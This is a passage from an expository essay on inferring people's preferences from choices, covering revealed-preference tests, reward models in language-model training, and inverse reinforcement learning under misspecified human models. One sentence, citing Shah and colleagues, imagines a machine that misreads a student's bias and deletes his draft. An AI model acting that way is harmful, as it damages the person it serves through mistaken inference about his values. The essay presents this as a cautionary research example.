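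The average index was 0.881 and the median 0.93. Only 269 people (22.8%) had no violations, and 45.2% scored above 0.95, a threshold the economist Hal Varian had suggested. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that no threshold is natural. Even so, households whose financial decision-maker scored one standard deviation higher in the experiment had 15–19% more wealth, after allowing for income, education and other characteristics.

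Someone can be perfectly consistent and still choose badly. A participant who always puts every point in the blue account scores 1, even though in many rounds the other account is cheaper and just as likely to pay. Choi and colleagues therefore doubled each person's record by adding its mirror image, with the accounts swapped, and the average index fell to 0.733. The inconsistent shopper's second purchase is the mirror image of her first, so someone who had made only the first would pass on the original record and fail on the doubled one. The doubled test also assumes that a person should not care which of two equally likely accounts the money comes from. This assumption is normative, though few people would reject it here.

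*Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) analysed a harder task in which 154 people divided their wealth among three assets without knowing the exact odds for two of them. Only 20 people (13%) were perfectly consistent with some utility function. None were perfectly consistent with expected utility, which weights the value of each payoff by its probability, when all three assets had equal odds. A score on this narrower expected-utility test combines inconsistency in people's choices with misfit from the chosen formula, so the misfit has to be measured separately.

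Consistency in one setting may not carry over to another. In *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,055 customers of a supermarket chain in southern China. They scored each customer's consistency in 22 experimental budget decisions and in 24 months of meat and vegetable purchases. The two scores were uncorrelated. Among 302 other customers, consistency scores on three experimental tasks, about risk, sharing and food, were moderately correlated.

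This makes it harder to read the index as a measure of a general ability to choose well, which is how Choi and colleagues interpreted its link with wealth. But the supermarket score is a rougher measure. It relies on monthly average prices, and Chen and colleagues found that purchases also varied with season, time of day and promotions. A shopper with stable tastes who cooks more stew in winter could look inconsistent.

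### Whether the test could have caught anyone

A high score means little unless we know how someone with no preferences would score. *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization* (Bronars, 1987) introduced a benchmark that economists still use. A computer simulates shoppers who pick a random point on each budget line, and the share who fail the test is its power.

The two budgets in the example make a weak test. Their lines cross, and a third of each line lies inside the other day's budget. A shopper fails only if both her purchases fall in those stretches. A shopper who chooses at random, with no preferences, would therefore pass eight times in nine. If the shopper had 30 to spend on the second day, the lines wouldn't cross and nobody could fail.

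Real data often resemble that last case. Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013), in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*, describe a concern about annual household data, in which incomes grow while relative prices barely move. Each year's budget then contains nearly everything the household could have bought the year before, so the household is almost certain to pass. Tolerating small violations weakens the test further. If we count an index of 0.8 or more as a pass in the two-budget example, the share of random shoppers who fail drops from 11% to 4%.

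The Dutch experiment was a much better test. All 25,000 simulated participants violated GARP, with an average index of 0.659. About 5% of them scored above 0.925, compared with more than half of the real participants. So chance doesn't explain the real scores, and most people's choices were fairly consistent.

But random choice is an easy benchmark to beat. A participant who splits the points equally every time to avoid thinking passes any such test. Choi and colleagues accept that people may be consistent because they follow simple rules, and that the preferences their choices reveal may not be their real ones. Andreoni and colleagues also propose drawing the simulated choices from other participants' actual choices, which makes the comparison more realistic. In *Are consumers rational?*, Cherchye, Demuynck and colleagues (2021) reverse the usual burden of proof by starting from the hypothesis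 that a consumer behaves randomly, and counting her as roughly maximising utility only if the data reject it.

If a person passes a powerful test, at least one utility function fits her recorded choices. She may not have had that function in mind, and it may not fit her choices next year. If she fails, no utility function over those goods fits exactly. She may have misclicked or miscalculated. She may also have changed what she compares her options with, in which case a utility function that included the comparison might fit. Most of the Dutch participants failed in this strict sense, but an average index of 0.881 is compatible with parameters that predict choices quite well.

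### Slips or several preferences

A person may violate GARP because she has one preference and makes mistakes, or because she has several preferences and follows each of them in different circumstances. The efficiency index can be the same in both cases. Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, proposes a way to tell them apart. An analyst looks for the set of rankings that minimises

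c × (number of rankings) + (number of unexplained choices),

where a choice is unexplained if none of the rankings would produce it. The cost c discourages him from adding a ranking unless it explains many choices. If c is very high, he always ends up with one ranking and treats everything else as error. If it is very low, he adds rankings until nothing is left over.

Her example is a set of restaurant menus with ten ordinary main dishes. Frog legs on the menu are a sign of a skilled chef, so diners tend to order dishes that are hard to prepare when they see frog legs and easy ones when they don't. In both cases they sometimes order something other than their favourite. The analyst sees only the menus and the orders. These are the expected results for 1,000 orders, with c set at 100 for illustration.

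| Rankings | Unexplained orders | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 534 | 634 |
| 2 | 69 | 269 |
| 3 | 37 | 337 |
| 4 | 5 | 405 |

The method selects two rankings, and would do so for any c from about 33 to 464. This wide range is reassuring because the analyst has no independent way to know the right value of c. Liang proves that, given enough data, the method finds the true number of rankings with high probability if the rankings differ sufficiently in the observed choices and errors are rare and scattered.

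Finding the rankings themselves is harder. Most sets of several rankings imply the same choices as some other set, so the analyst can't tell them apart even with error-free data. He can still learn which choices the rankings allow, and under certain conditions he can recover the exact rankings if the data also include the circumstances of each choice. For the Saturday worker, the data would need to include whether each offer came by letter or by phone.

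Liang treats choices that follow a second preference as deliberate, and so relevant to the person's welfare, and treats errors as harmful. The statistics can't establish that. The worker regrets the coin tosses her friend talks her into, but she accepts them as regularly as if she really preferred them, so the method would count them as a second ranking and not as mistakes.

### One person and a group

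Many preference models pool choices from a lot of people, and pooling can create cycles that no individual has. Suppose three people rank options A, B and C as follows.

| Person | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose each member of a group has a perfect utility function, but two out of three prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A. No ranking fits these majority choices, which form a Condorcet cycle. This doesn't show that any member lacks a ranking.

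The same problem arises in the training of language models. Developers use people's comparisons of answers to fit a reward model, which gives each answer a score. Most use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people choose answer A over answer B is

P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)),

where r is the score. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 0.69 gives 67%. Once the scores are fitted, the developers train the language model to produce answers that score highly. As Lambert, in *The Nature of Preferences*, puts it, this compresses something with many dimensions into a single number.

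To match the choices of the three people above, A's score would have to be 0.69 higher than B's, B's 0.69 higher than C's, and C's 0.69 higher than A's. No set of scores can do this, because the differences from A to B to C and back to A must add up to zero. If each pair is compared equally often, the best fit gives all three options the same score and predicts 50% for every pair instead of the observed 67%. More data from the same three people would not improve the fit, but a separate set of scores for each person would fit perfectly.

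Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, consider a reward model that only has to give the higher score to whichever of two answers the majority prefers. They show that, if there are no ties, such a model exists exactly when the majority preferences contain no Condorcet cycle. A cycle is therefore an obstacle for any rule that gives each answer a single score, not just for the Bradley–Terry formula.

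They also estimate how often cycles occur. With three answers, about 6% of the possible ways to divide a population among the six rankings produce one. If at least three people rank n answers independently and every ranking is equally likely, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as n grows. It is at least 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n) for some positive constants c₁ and c₂. Because equally likely rankings are unrealistic, Liu and colleagues also prove a similar result for the Luce model. In that model, each answer has a weight, and people build their rankings from the top, choosing each next answer with a probability proportional to its weight.

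These results are weaker than the word "impossibility" in the title suggests. One cycle among thousands of answers rules out a perfect reward model, but not one that is right about nearly every pair. The Luce model result also assumes that the weights stay within fixed limits, so no answer is overwhelmingly better than the rest, however many there are. Under that model, the chance that a randomly chosen person ranks one answer above another is the first answer's weight divided by the sum of the two weights. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with r equal to the logarithm of the weight. One score per answer therefore describes the whole population exactly, and the cycles appear because a small panel is an uneven sample of it. With a fixed set of answers whose weights differ, a large enough panel will almost certainly show no cycle. But if a third of the population held each of the three rankings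 in the table, the cycle would remain however many people we asked.

Developers can avoid the single score by modelling the probability for each pair of answers directly. Nash learning from human feedback, a method from Google DeepMind, does this and trains a language model to give answers that people prefer to a rival model's. With the three rankings above, it would give each answer a third of the time, whereas a reward model has no basis for choosing among them. The pairwise model represents the group's choices accurately, including the cycle, but it doesn't show what any one member wants.

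A single person can produce the same figures as the group. Suppose the Saturday worker ranks three jobs ABC when she is rested, BCA when she is tired and CAB when she is short of money. If she is in each state equally often, her pooled choices show the same three majorities of 67%. An analyst who sees only the totals can't tell whether they came from three people with stable preferences or one person whose preferences change. He needs to know who made each choice and in what circumstances. Developers of language models can fit their training data separately for each person only if they keep that information.

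## Measure how far the best parameters fall short

A formula can fit a shopper's choices badly because the choices contradict one another or because the formula has the wrong shape. A better formula would fix only the second problem, since no utility function can perfectly fit contradictory choices. Halevy and colleagues measure both problems in wasted money, so they can calculate how much of the total misfit comes from each.

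### Splitting the misfit

Their measure is the money metric index. To compute it, an analyst picks a utility function and uses it to score what a shopper bought on a given day. He then finds the cheapest bundle, at that day's prices, that scores at least as high. If she spent 10 and that bundle costs 8, she wasted 20% of her budget according to that function. He averages the waste over all her purchases and adjusts the function's parameters to minimize the average.

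The inconsistent shopper bought (2, 4) at prices of 1 and 2, then (4, 2) at prices of 2 and 1, and spent 10 each time. Suppose the analyst's formula is x^a × y^(1−a), where x and y are the amounts of the two goods. The average waste is smallest at a = 0.5, which ranks bundles in the same order as x × y, so her two bundles tie. On each day she could have bought the other bundle for 8, and nothing as good cost less, so she wasted 20% of her spending both times.

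Another formula could imply less waste, but only down to a limit. Any utility function must score one of the two bundles at least as high as the other. If (2, 4) scores at least as high, she wasted at least 20% on the second day, when she paid 10 for (4, 2) and could have had (2, 4) for 8. Under some of these functions, she wasted nothing on the first day, and her average waste over the two days can be as close to 10% as we like.

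| Utility function | Waste on day 1 | Waste on day 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the form x^a × y^(1−a) | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Best of any shape | 0% | 20% | 10% |

The 10% in the last row is inconsistency, and the other 10 points are misspecification, which comes from requiring this formula. Halevy and colleagues prove that the total always splits into these two parts. The inconsistency part equals an index that Varian proposed in 1990, which resembles Afriat's but cuts each budget separately, by just enough to remove the strict cycles. The sizes of the two parts depend on how the analyst averages the waste. Halevy and colleagues mostly use the root mean square, which gives large wastes more weight, and by that measure the shopper's 20% is about 14 points of inconsistency and 6 of misspecification.

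They tried the method on an older laboratory experiment with much the same two-account task as the Dutch survey. Their formula was disappointment aversion, which scores a division as

γ × w(larger payoff) + (1 − γ) × w(smaller payoff),

where w is a curve with one adjustable number. At γ = 0.5 this is expected utility, and a lower γ means that the worse payoff counts for more. Two of the participants show why the split is useful.

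| | GARP violations | Inconsistency | Misspecification | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject 320 | 0 | 0% | 13.2% | 13.2% |
| Subject 209 | 114 | 2.9% | 2.7% | 5.6% |

Subject 320's choices are perfectly consistent, so some utility function fits them exactly, but the disappointment aversion model fits them poorly. The model fits subject 209's choices much better, even though they repeatedly conflict with each other. An analyst who saw only the ranking test would have expected the model to fit subject 320 better.

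Halevy and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 203 people, mostly undergraduates at the University of British Columbia, who each chose from 22 budget lines. Misspecification was at most 5% for about two thirds of them. It made up more than 90% of the total misfit for about three quarters of them, and at least half for everyone. Most of the misfit in this group therefore came from the formula, which is evidence against the idea that people's choices are too contradictory for any utility function to describe.

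I would be less sure of the 90% than the figures suggest, if only because the index has no term for random error.

If a slip doesn't conflict with another purchase, the record stays consistent and the slip is counted as a failure of the formula. With only 22 purchases per person, many slips could go unnoticed this way. The opposite error can occur on long records, where the exact inconsistency index can take too long to compute. Rough methods overestimate the index, which makes the formula look better than it is. Halevy and colleagues left out nine of the 47 people in the older experiment for this reason.

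They also checked whether describing people's choices required the extra parameter. Fixing γ at 0.5 turns the formula into expected utility, and they counted a person as well described by expected utility if this raised misspecification by less than a tenth. About 41% of the people they could assess passed (80 of 196), as did 32% in the older experiment (11 of 34). With a different curve for w, the share was about 45% in both experiments. The cut-off is arbitrary, but more than half of the people were clearly better described by a formula inconsistent with expected utility.

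### Two ways of fitting the same choices

Most researchers fit such formulas by least squares, which picks the parameters whose predicted bundles lie closest to the bundles people bought. Least squares and the money metric index can give very different parameters for the same formula and purchases. Halevy and colleagues designed their experiment to find out which parameters were better.

As soon as a student had made the 22 choices, a computer fitted the formula both ways. It then built nine pairs of options for that student, each with a sure payment and a risky one. For each pair, one fit predicted that the student would choose the sure payment, and the other predicted the risky one. The students didn't know that their earlier choices had shaped the pairs.

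The money metric fit was right in 986 of 1,827 choices (54.0%), and least squares was right in the other 46.0%. A lead of that size would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.0004). The money metric got at least seven of the nine pairs right for 61 students, and least squares did so for 42. The money metric's lead was largest among the 29 students for whom both methods estimated γ to be above 0.5, meaning that the better payoff counted for more. For those students, it was right 62.5% of the time.

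The computer selected pairs on which the two fits disagreed, and it often set the sure payment halfway between their two valuations of the risk, so many of the choices were close. The 54% therefore doesn't show how well the formula predicts ordinary choices. But the experiment does show that the fitting method alone can change the parameters enough to reverse a prediction. This supports the view that values are hard to infer, since poor parameters may result from the method even when the formula and the data are fine.

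### The noise ceiling

Many studies fit one set of parameters to a whole group. Even a perfect formula then makes errors, because people give different answers to the same question. If 70% of people accept a gamble, a prediction based only on the gamble can be right for at most 70% of them. This limit is called the noise ceiling. When a study measures error instead of accuracy, the limit is a floor.

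Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, use the floor to judge how good a model is. They define

completeness = (naive error − model error) / (naive error − lowest achievable error),

where the naive error comes from a simple rule such as guessing. Suppose the naive error is 0.25, the model's error is 0.12 and the lowest achievable error is 0.10. Completeness is then 0.13 / 0.15, or 87%. The model removes only about half of the naive error, but no other model with the same information could remove much more.

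A lookup table provides an estimate of the floor. For each question, it records the average answer of some participants and uses that average to predict the answers of the others. This works well only when many people have answered each question.

Their main example is an experiment in which 179 students in Zurich valued 50 gambles, each with two possible payoffs. For each gamble, the students gave a certainty equivalent, the smallest sure payment they would take instead. The naive rule predicts that this will equal the gamble's average payoff. The model is cumulative prospect theory, which treats gains and losses differently and replaces each probability with a weight that can be larger or smaller.

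| Predictor | Mean squared error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Average payoff | 103.81 | 0% |
| Cumulative prospect theory | 68.43 | 92% |
| Lookup table | 65.58 | 100% |

An error of 68.43 is close to the lowest that anyone could achieve from the payoffs and probabilities alone, even though it is still about two-thirds of 103.81. The measure can also show that a model is weak. When people made up sequences of coin flips, the better of two theories predicted the eighth flip from the first seven with an error of 0.2492, against 0.25 for a naive guess. The lowest achievable error was 0.2441, so the theory was only 14% complete.

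The floor depends on the information used to make the predictions. Fudenberg and colleagues sorted the Zurich students into three groups by their answers to five of the gambles, then predicted their answers to the other 45. The floor fell to 55.45, so some of the apparent noise came from stable differences between people. Prospect theory, with separate parameters for each group, had an error of 57.14 and was 96% complete.

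So a completeness of 92% for one shared parameter set doesn't show that each student has parameters that predict their answers well. A student's parameters could be far from the average but predict their answers perfectly, or the student could be close to the average but answer erratically. To separate these cases, researchers would have to fit parameters to each student separately and ask the same questions more than once, so that the floor reflected how much one person's answers vary.

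### Whether the formula could have failed

Fudenberg and Liang (2020) point out that if a theory can approximate most patterns of behaviour, fitting real data well is little evidence that it is relevant. The ranking test had the same weakness when budgets hardly overlapped, because nearly everyone passed.

Fudenberg, Gao and Liang, in *How Flexible Is That Functional Form?*, measure a formula's flexibility by fitting it to invented data. They generate random sets of answers for a group of gambles and keep only the sets in which every answer lies between the gamble's two payoffs and a plainly better gamble gets a higher answer. They fit the formula to many of these sets and divide its average error by that of the naive rule. The result, called the formula's restrictiveness, ranges from 0 for a formula that fits everything to 1 for one that does no better than the naive rule. These are the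 results for the 25 Zurich gambles that involved only gains.

| Formula | Parameters | Restrictiveness | Completeness on real answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative prospect theory | 3 | 0.28 | 95% |
| Disappointment aversion | 2 | 0.47 | 27% |

Prospect theory removes 72% of the naive error even when the answers are random, which makes its 95% on real answers less impressive. Disappointment aversion removes 53% of the error on random answers but only 27% of the removable error on real ones. It rules out more behaviour than prospect theory does, including some things people actually do.

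That seems to clash with the Canadian experiment, where disappointment aversion described most students well. But each of those students had their own parameters, and both accounts were always equally likely to pay, so the experiment didn't test whether the formula describes how people respond to different probabilities. Parameters that fit one kind of question well may fit another poorly.

Harder questions test a theory more strictly. Prospect theory's restrictiveness was 0.57 on a set of gambles with three possible payoffs and 0.83 on a set with six, so a good fit on the six-payoff set would be much stronger evidence. The parameter that bends the theory's probability curve greatly improves the fit to real answers and adds little flexibility. The parameter that raises or lowers the whole curve adds a lot of flexibility but improves the fit only a little.

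Flexibility matters less if researchers commit to parameter values in advance. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (Einsiedler, 2026) draws the parameters from ranges based on earlier studies instead of fitting them to the new data. On the Zurich gambles with gains, prospect theory kept 66% of the completeness it had when fitted, expected utility kept 85% and disappointment aversion kept 3%. Those ranges also exclude most of the behaviour that the formulas alone allow, so prospect theory as economists use it is considerably less flexible than its equation.

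None of this supports the claim that no parameter set is good enough for prediction. If a flexible formula predicts new answers well, it has a good parameter set, even if it could have matched many other patterns. But flexibility does weaken the inference from good predictions to what people want. A bent probability curve fits equally well whether people care about probabilities in that way or merely misjudge them.

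### When a network predicts better

Neural networks can find patterns that no theorist has written down, so they offer another way to see what a formula misses. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) collected choices on nearly 10,000 pairs of gambles. They used neural networks to learn the curves in expected utility and prospect theory from the data, then relaxed the theories' assumptions step by step.

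One of these steps, between two kinds of neural network, bears directly on whether good parameters exist. The first kind must give each gamble a single score, whatever the alternative, so it is still a preference model with a very flexible formula. The second kind takes both gambles as input and can value one differently depending on the other. It predicted better, so assuming that each gamble has a fixed worth reduced accuracy somewhat. A much simpler model came close to the best network by mixing two utility curves and two probability curves in proportions that depended on the pair of gambles.

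This result is better evidence against fixed values than the failure of any one formula, but it comes from pooled choices. As the example of the three people showed, majorities can be cyclic even when each person's ranking is stable. The result is therefore evidence against a single set of scores for everybody, and less clearly against a separate set for each person.

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, went further and dropped the preference model altogether. They trained a large language model, Centaur, on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices. None of Centaur's billions of parameters stands for what a person wants, but it predicted the choices of new participants better than specialised psychological models in almost every experiment.

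Critics doubt that Centaur behaves like a person. In its main tests, it predicted each choice after reading the participant's real earlier choices. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) accept that it predicts well but found that the behaviour it generates on its own differs systematically from people's. A model can use a person's earlier choices to predict the next one without having captured what produced those choices.

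Even if Centaur were flawless, its lead over the rival formulas would show only that they miss something. The Saturday worker's employer still has a good parameter set if his formula meets his standard, even if a network predicts better. A network's lack of preference parameters also doesn't show that people lack preferences. A network trained on the choices of someone who maximised a utility function perfectly could predict every choice and still contain no number labelled as a taste for money.

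Researchers could learn more by running the ranking test on the network's predictions. They could give the network one person's past choices, have it predict what that person would buy under many overlapping budgets, and look for strict cycles. If the predictions were accurate and free of cycles, the only problem with the older formulas would be their shape. Large cycles in accurate predictions would count against every utility function over those goods.

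However, the predictions would have to be accurate on those budgets, and networks may be least accurate on unfamiliar questions. Fudenberg and colleagues cite a comparison on similar gambles in which flexible machine-learning models carried over to new settings less well than economic models did. A formula that predicts familiar gambles less accurately than a network may therefore still be better at predicting a choice the person has never faced.

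## Test the search on agents whose preferences are known

When no parameters seem to fit a person, good parameters may not exist, or the method may be unable to find them. Researchers can test the method separately by giving it the choices of a simulated person whose preferences they specified. Good parameters are then known to exist, so if the method doesn't find them, the problem is in the method or the data.

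### Parameter recovery

Psychologists call this test parameter recovery. Wilson and Collins (2019) describe the steps in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data*. A researcher chooses parameter values, simulates the choices of someone with those values, fits the model to the simulated choices, and compares the estimates with the chosen values. She repeats this for many values. A weak match suggests a bug in the code, which Wilson and Collins say is fairly likely in their experience, or an experiment that yields too little information.

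One demonstration of this test uses simulated gamblers who play two slot machines, one paying out 20% of the time and the other 80%. Each gambler has a learning rate, which sets how far one result shifts their opinion of a machine, and a consistency parameter, which sets how reliably they play the machine they currently rate higher. With 1,000 gamblers making 1,000 plays each, the fit recovered both parameters fairly well overall, but it recovered consistency best when it was between 1 and 10. Above that range, gamblers with different consistency parameters behave almost identically. Learning rate estimates were also worse for gamblers whose consistency was outside the range.

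A method can therefore work for some people and not for others, so the test has to cover the right people. *A drift-diffusion model of temporal generalization outperforms existing models*, a study of how people judge durations, drew its simulated values from distributions fitted to the values estimated for real participants. This keeps the test realistic, but the estimates came from the method being tested, and the researchers first removed the outliers. *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* instead drew values from broad ranges and reported good recovery for 200 simulated agents.

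Nobody knows a real person's true parameters, so we have to judge failure by something observable, such as poor predictions of new choices. Suppose we think a woman is equally likely to have good parameters or none, and the method fails on her. If the method succeeds with 95% of simulated people, the probability that she has none rises to about 95%. If it succeeds with only 40%, the probability rises to about 63%, because the method would often have failed even if she had good parameters.

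The first figure assumes that she resembles the simulated people. Wilson and Collins call successful recovery a best-case scenario, because the mind is probably much more complicated than any model of it. She might have definite preferences but make mistakes that no simulated person made.

### Too few choices, or the wrong ones

With a number b added for a person's consistency, the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

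P = 1 / (1 + e^(−b·d)),

where P is the probability that she picks the better of two options and d is the difference in utility between them. When b is zero, she picks at random. As b grows, she picks the better option more reliably.

If b and d are both 1, she picks the better option 73% of the time. If a researcher knows d and wants to estimate b, the estimate will usually fall between 0.4 and 1.6 after 50 choices, and between 0.7 and 1.3 after 200. Halving the uncertainty takes four times as much data. Simulations can show in advance how many choices a study needs.

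More data won't help if the choices are uninformative. Suppose the Saturday worker's employer only ever offers her the coin toss. It scores 100m − 100r, so m = 2 with r = 0.5 and m = 1.7 with r = 0.2 both give 150, and we can't tell from her choices which pair is right. We could tell if she were offered $55 for certain. That offer scores 110 with the first pair, so she would take it, and 93.5 with the second, so she would stay at home. In a recovery test with this problem, the estimates of m and r rise and fall together even though the simulated values were unrelated. Wilson and Collins recommend checking for this.

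The formula for P has a similar trade-off between b and d. A person with b = 2 and d = 0.5 picks the better option 73% of the time, and so does a person with b = 1 and d = 1. One might try to separate the two by adding a second choice whose utility gap is a known multiple of the first. Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, mentions paying people in lottery tickets as a way to create such a choice. If they maximise expected utility, two tickets are worth exactly twice as much as one.

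| Choice | b = 2, first gap 0.5 | b = 1, first gap 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | 73% | 73% |
| Gap twice as large as the first | 88% | 88% |
| Gap of exactly 1 | 88% | 73% |

Doubling the gap doubles b·d in both cases, so the predictions still agree, and the same is true of any other known ratio. We can use the tickets to test the formula, since a result of 95% would fit neither column, but we can tell the two people apart only if we know the size of a gap.

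Utility has no natural unit, so the researcher has to define one, for example by setting the utility gap between two particular jobs to 1. For one person whose consistency never changes, this is only a choice of scale. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the equivalent point about sequences of decisions, where misjudging how randomly someone chooses scales all their inferred rewards by the same factor. The unit matters more when we compare people. A woman who cares a lot but chooses carelessly can make the same choices as one who cares little but chooses carefully. To tell them apart, the researcher has to assume that some utility gap is equally large for both.

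Researchers can remedy uninformative choices by asking better questions, like those a computer built for each Canadian student to distinguish between two fitting methods. If they can't ask questions, they may be able to observe people in more varied environments. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a review, cites a proof that sufficiently different environments can make an inferred reward usable in new ones, even if the data don't determine that reward completely.

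Mistakes can be informative too. Suppose two prizes lie beside a dangerous hole. A sensible person stays away whichever prize she prefers, so her behaviour doesn't reveal her preference, but an overoptimistic person heads for the one she likes better. Chan, Critch and Dragan use a similar example in *Human irrationality* (2021). They found that an observer who knows what kind of bias a person has can sometimes learn more from her than from someone who chooses perfectly.

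### Wrong assumptions about mistakes

The observer has to know the bias, though. Ordinary parameter recovery can't show that he has assumed the wrong one, because it uses the same model to simulate the choices and to fit them. A harder test is to simulate people who make one kind of mistake and fit a model that assumes another.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, give an example of what can go wrong when a machine assumes the wrong bias. A graduate student starts a paper a month before it is due, expecting it to take two weeks, but misses the deadline after several late nights because he underestimated the work. A machine that assumes he overvalues short-term pleasures might conclude that he enjoys writing at night, and delete his draft so that he can enjoy writing it again.

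Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, asked whether small errors in the assumed model of a person cause only small errors in the inferred reward. In one set of tests, simulated pilots tried to land a spacecraft in a video game, and the method had to infer from their flying where the landing pad was. Some pilots misjudged the effect of the engines, and others were still learning. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing the game, who often crashed before moving far enough sideways, and trained a program to imitate them. The error in the inferred location shrank as the method's model of the pilot became more like this program.

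Hong and colleagues also proved that for some ways of choosing that differ only slightly from the assumed one, the inferred parameters can be very far from the truth. The proof requires a person whose bias happens to affect exactly the recorded actions, which they consider unlikely. They also proved that, under a condition on how smoothly behaviour responds to rewards, the expected squared error in the parameters is at most proportional to the average difference between assumed and real behaviour. They acknowledge that some simple navigation problems violate this condition. Their experiments were also easy in one respect, since each had only one unknown number to infer.

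Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are more pessimistic. They argue that the distance between two sets of parameters is a poor measure of error, because doubling every reward changes the numbers but not what the person prefers. Their own measure runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 only when two reward functions rank all ways of behaving in the same order. By this measure, even a tiny mistake about how much a person discounts the future, or about what their actions lead to, can produce an error of about 0.5, which means the inferred rewards are almost unrelated to the real ones.

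Small mistakes can matter this much when large rewards and costs nearly cancel. Suppose a woman is indifferent between taking and refusing a treat worth 1,000 today that brings some cost tomorrow. If she values things 1% less for each day's delay, the cost must be about 1,010. An observer who thinks the figure is 2% will infer a cost of about 1,020. If someone then offers her 1,015 tomorrow to bear the same cost, she should accept, but the observer will predict that she refuses.

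By contrast, as the example of b and d suggests, a wrong value for consistency multiplies all the gaps by the same factor, so it doesn't change the ranking.

The two papers are compatible. Skalse and Abate show that no guarantee covers every reward function a person might have, while Hong and colleagues show that some plausible mistakes did limited harm in a few simple tasks. Neither paper measures how often real preferences resemble the bad cases. Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out some reward functions in advance might help, provided the true one isn't among them.

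### Learning the mistakes from data

Shah and colleagues tried to avoid assuming any particular bias by having a neural network learn how a person turns wants into actions. They simulated six kinds of people moving around a 14-by-14 grid in which seven squares had positive or negative rewards. One kind planned perfectly, and three others were short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident, respectively. The fifth gave in to nearby temptations, while the sixth foresaw them and took a longer route to avoid them. Each kind came in two versions, one of which also made random errors.

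The method received 8,000 examples of behaviour. One version was given the rewards for 7,000 of them, learned from those how the person plans, and then inferred the rewards for the other 1,000. Another version was given no rewards. It started with a network trained to plan perfectly, then adjusted the network and its estimates of the rewards together. Shah and colleagues scored each method by planning perfectly for the rewards it inferred and measuring how much of the maximum true reward this earned.

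| Method | People without random errors | People with random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes perfect planning | 87% | 47% |
| Network that assumes random errors | 75% | 85% |
| Network that learns from known rewards | 87% | 92% |
| Network that starts from perfect planning and adjusts | 87% | 86% |
| Network that learns everything from scratch | 3% | 3% |
| Exact calculation that assumes perfect planning | 96% | 48% |

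Learning people's mistakes was safer than making a wrong assumption about them. Shah and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the network's inaccuracy outweighed this benefit. That is true for people without random errors, for whom exact calculation did best. But exact calculation did very badly on most of the others because its assumption about their mistakes was wrong, and both successful learning methods beat it on average across all twelve kinds of people. Shah told Filan that he had expected known rewards to help much more than they did.

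When Shah and colleagues moved the walls and kept the rewards, the network that learned everything from scratch predicted people's next moves better than any other method did. For perfect planners, it was right 72% of the time, against 64% for the network that started from perfect planning. Yet the rewards it inferred were almost useless. Nothing in its training distinguished a person who pursues good things from one who pursues bad things and always fails, so it could predict behaviour well even when its split between wants and mistakes was meaningless.

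The successful methods avoided this by supplementing behaviour with either the rewards in some tasks or the assumption that people plan fairly well. For real people, both are normative assumptions. The methods also needed each person to plan the same way in every task. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work on human mistakes assumes fixed behaviour, although people change how they act as they learn.

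### A search that stops early or takes too long

Even with good data and the right model, the software may not find the best parameters. Most fitting programs start from a guess and adjust it until no small change improves the fit, so they can stop at a setting that is better than its neighbours but far from the best. Wilson and Collins recommend starting from many random points and keeping the best result. If more starting points no longer improve that result, the search has probably been thorough enough.

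With simulated people, the researcher can check the search more directly by scoring the true parameters on the same choices and comparing their score with that of the parameters the software found. If the true parameters score higher, the search stopped too early. If they score lower, the search found parameters that fit this sample better than the true ones, and the error comes from the data.

To check whether any utility function fits a shopper's purchases exactly, a computer looks for strict cycles. The work grows roughly with the cube of the number of purchases, so 50 purchases take about 125,000 simple steps, which is almost instantaneous. If there is a cycle, the computer must find the largest set of purchases without one to learn how many some utility function could fit, and that search can take too long however well anyone programs it.

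This is much harder, because removing one purchase may break several cycles, and which one to remove depends on which others are removed. There are about 34 million possible sets to check for 25 purchases and more than a thousand trillion for 50. Clever methods skip most of them and often finish quickly. But the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every long record, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

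It can therefore be easier to settle whether a perfect utility function exists than to find the best imperfect one. But the exact test is of limited help because most people fail it. The commenter who argued with Steiner was interested in parameters that come close, and checking whether any ranking fits nine purchases in ten is the hard problem again. The efficiency index is an exception because a computer can find it quickly by repeating the cycle check with smaller and smaller budgets. However, it measures the size of the worst violation, not how many choices a ranking could fit.

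If a search runs out of time before finding a good parameter set, one may still exist. The remedies are a faster method, a shorter record or an approximate answer with a known margin of error.

### Unlimited data and computing power

Unlimited data and computing power would remove three of the four causes of failure, leaving only wrong assumptions about mistakes. Researchers would have enough choices to learn from, could ask any question and could search every parameter set. *What is ambitious value learning?* assumes unlimited data and computing power, and says this removes practical problems such as searches that get stuck.

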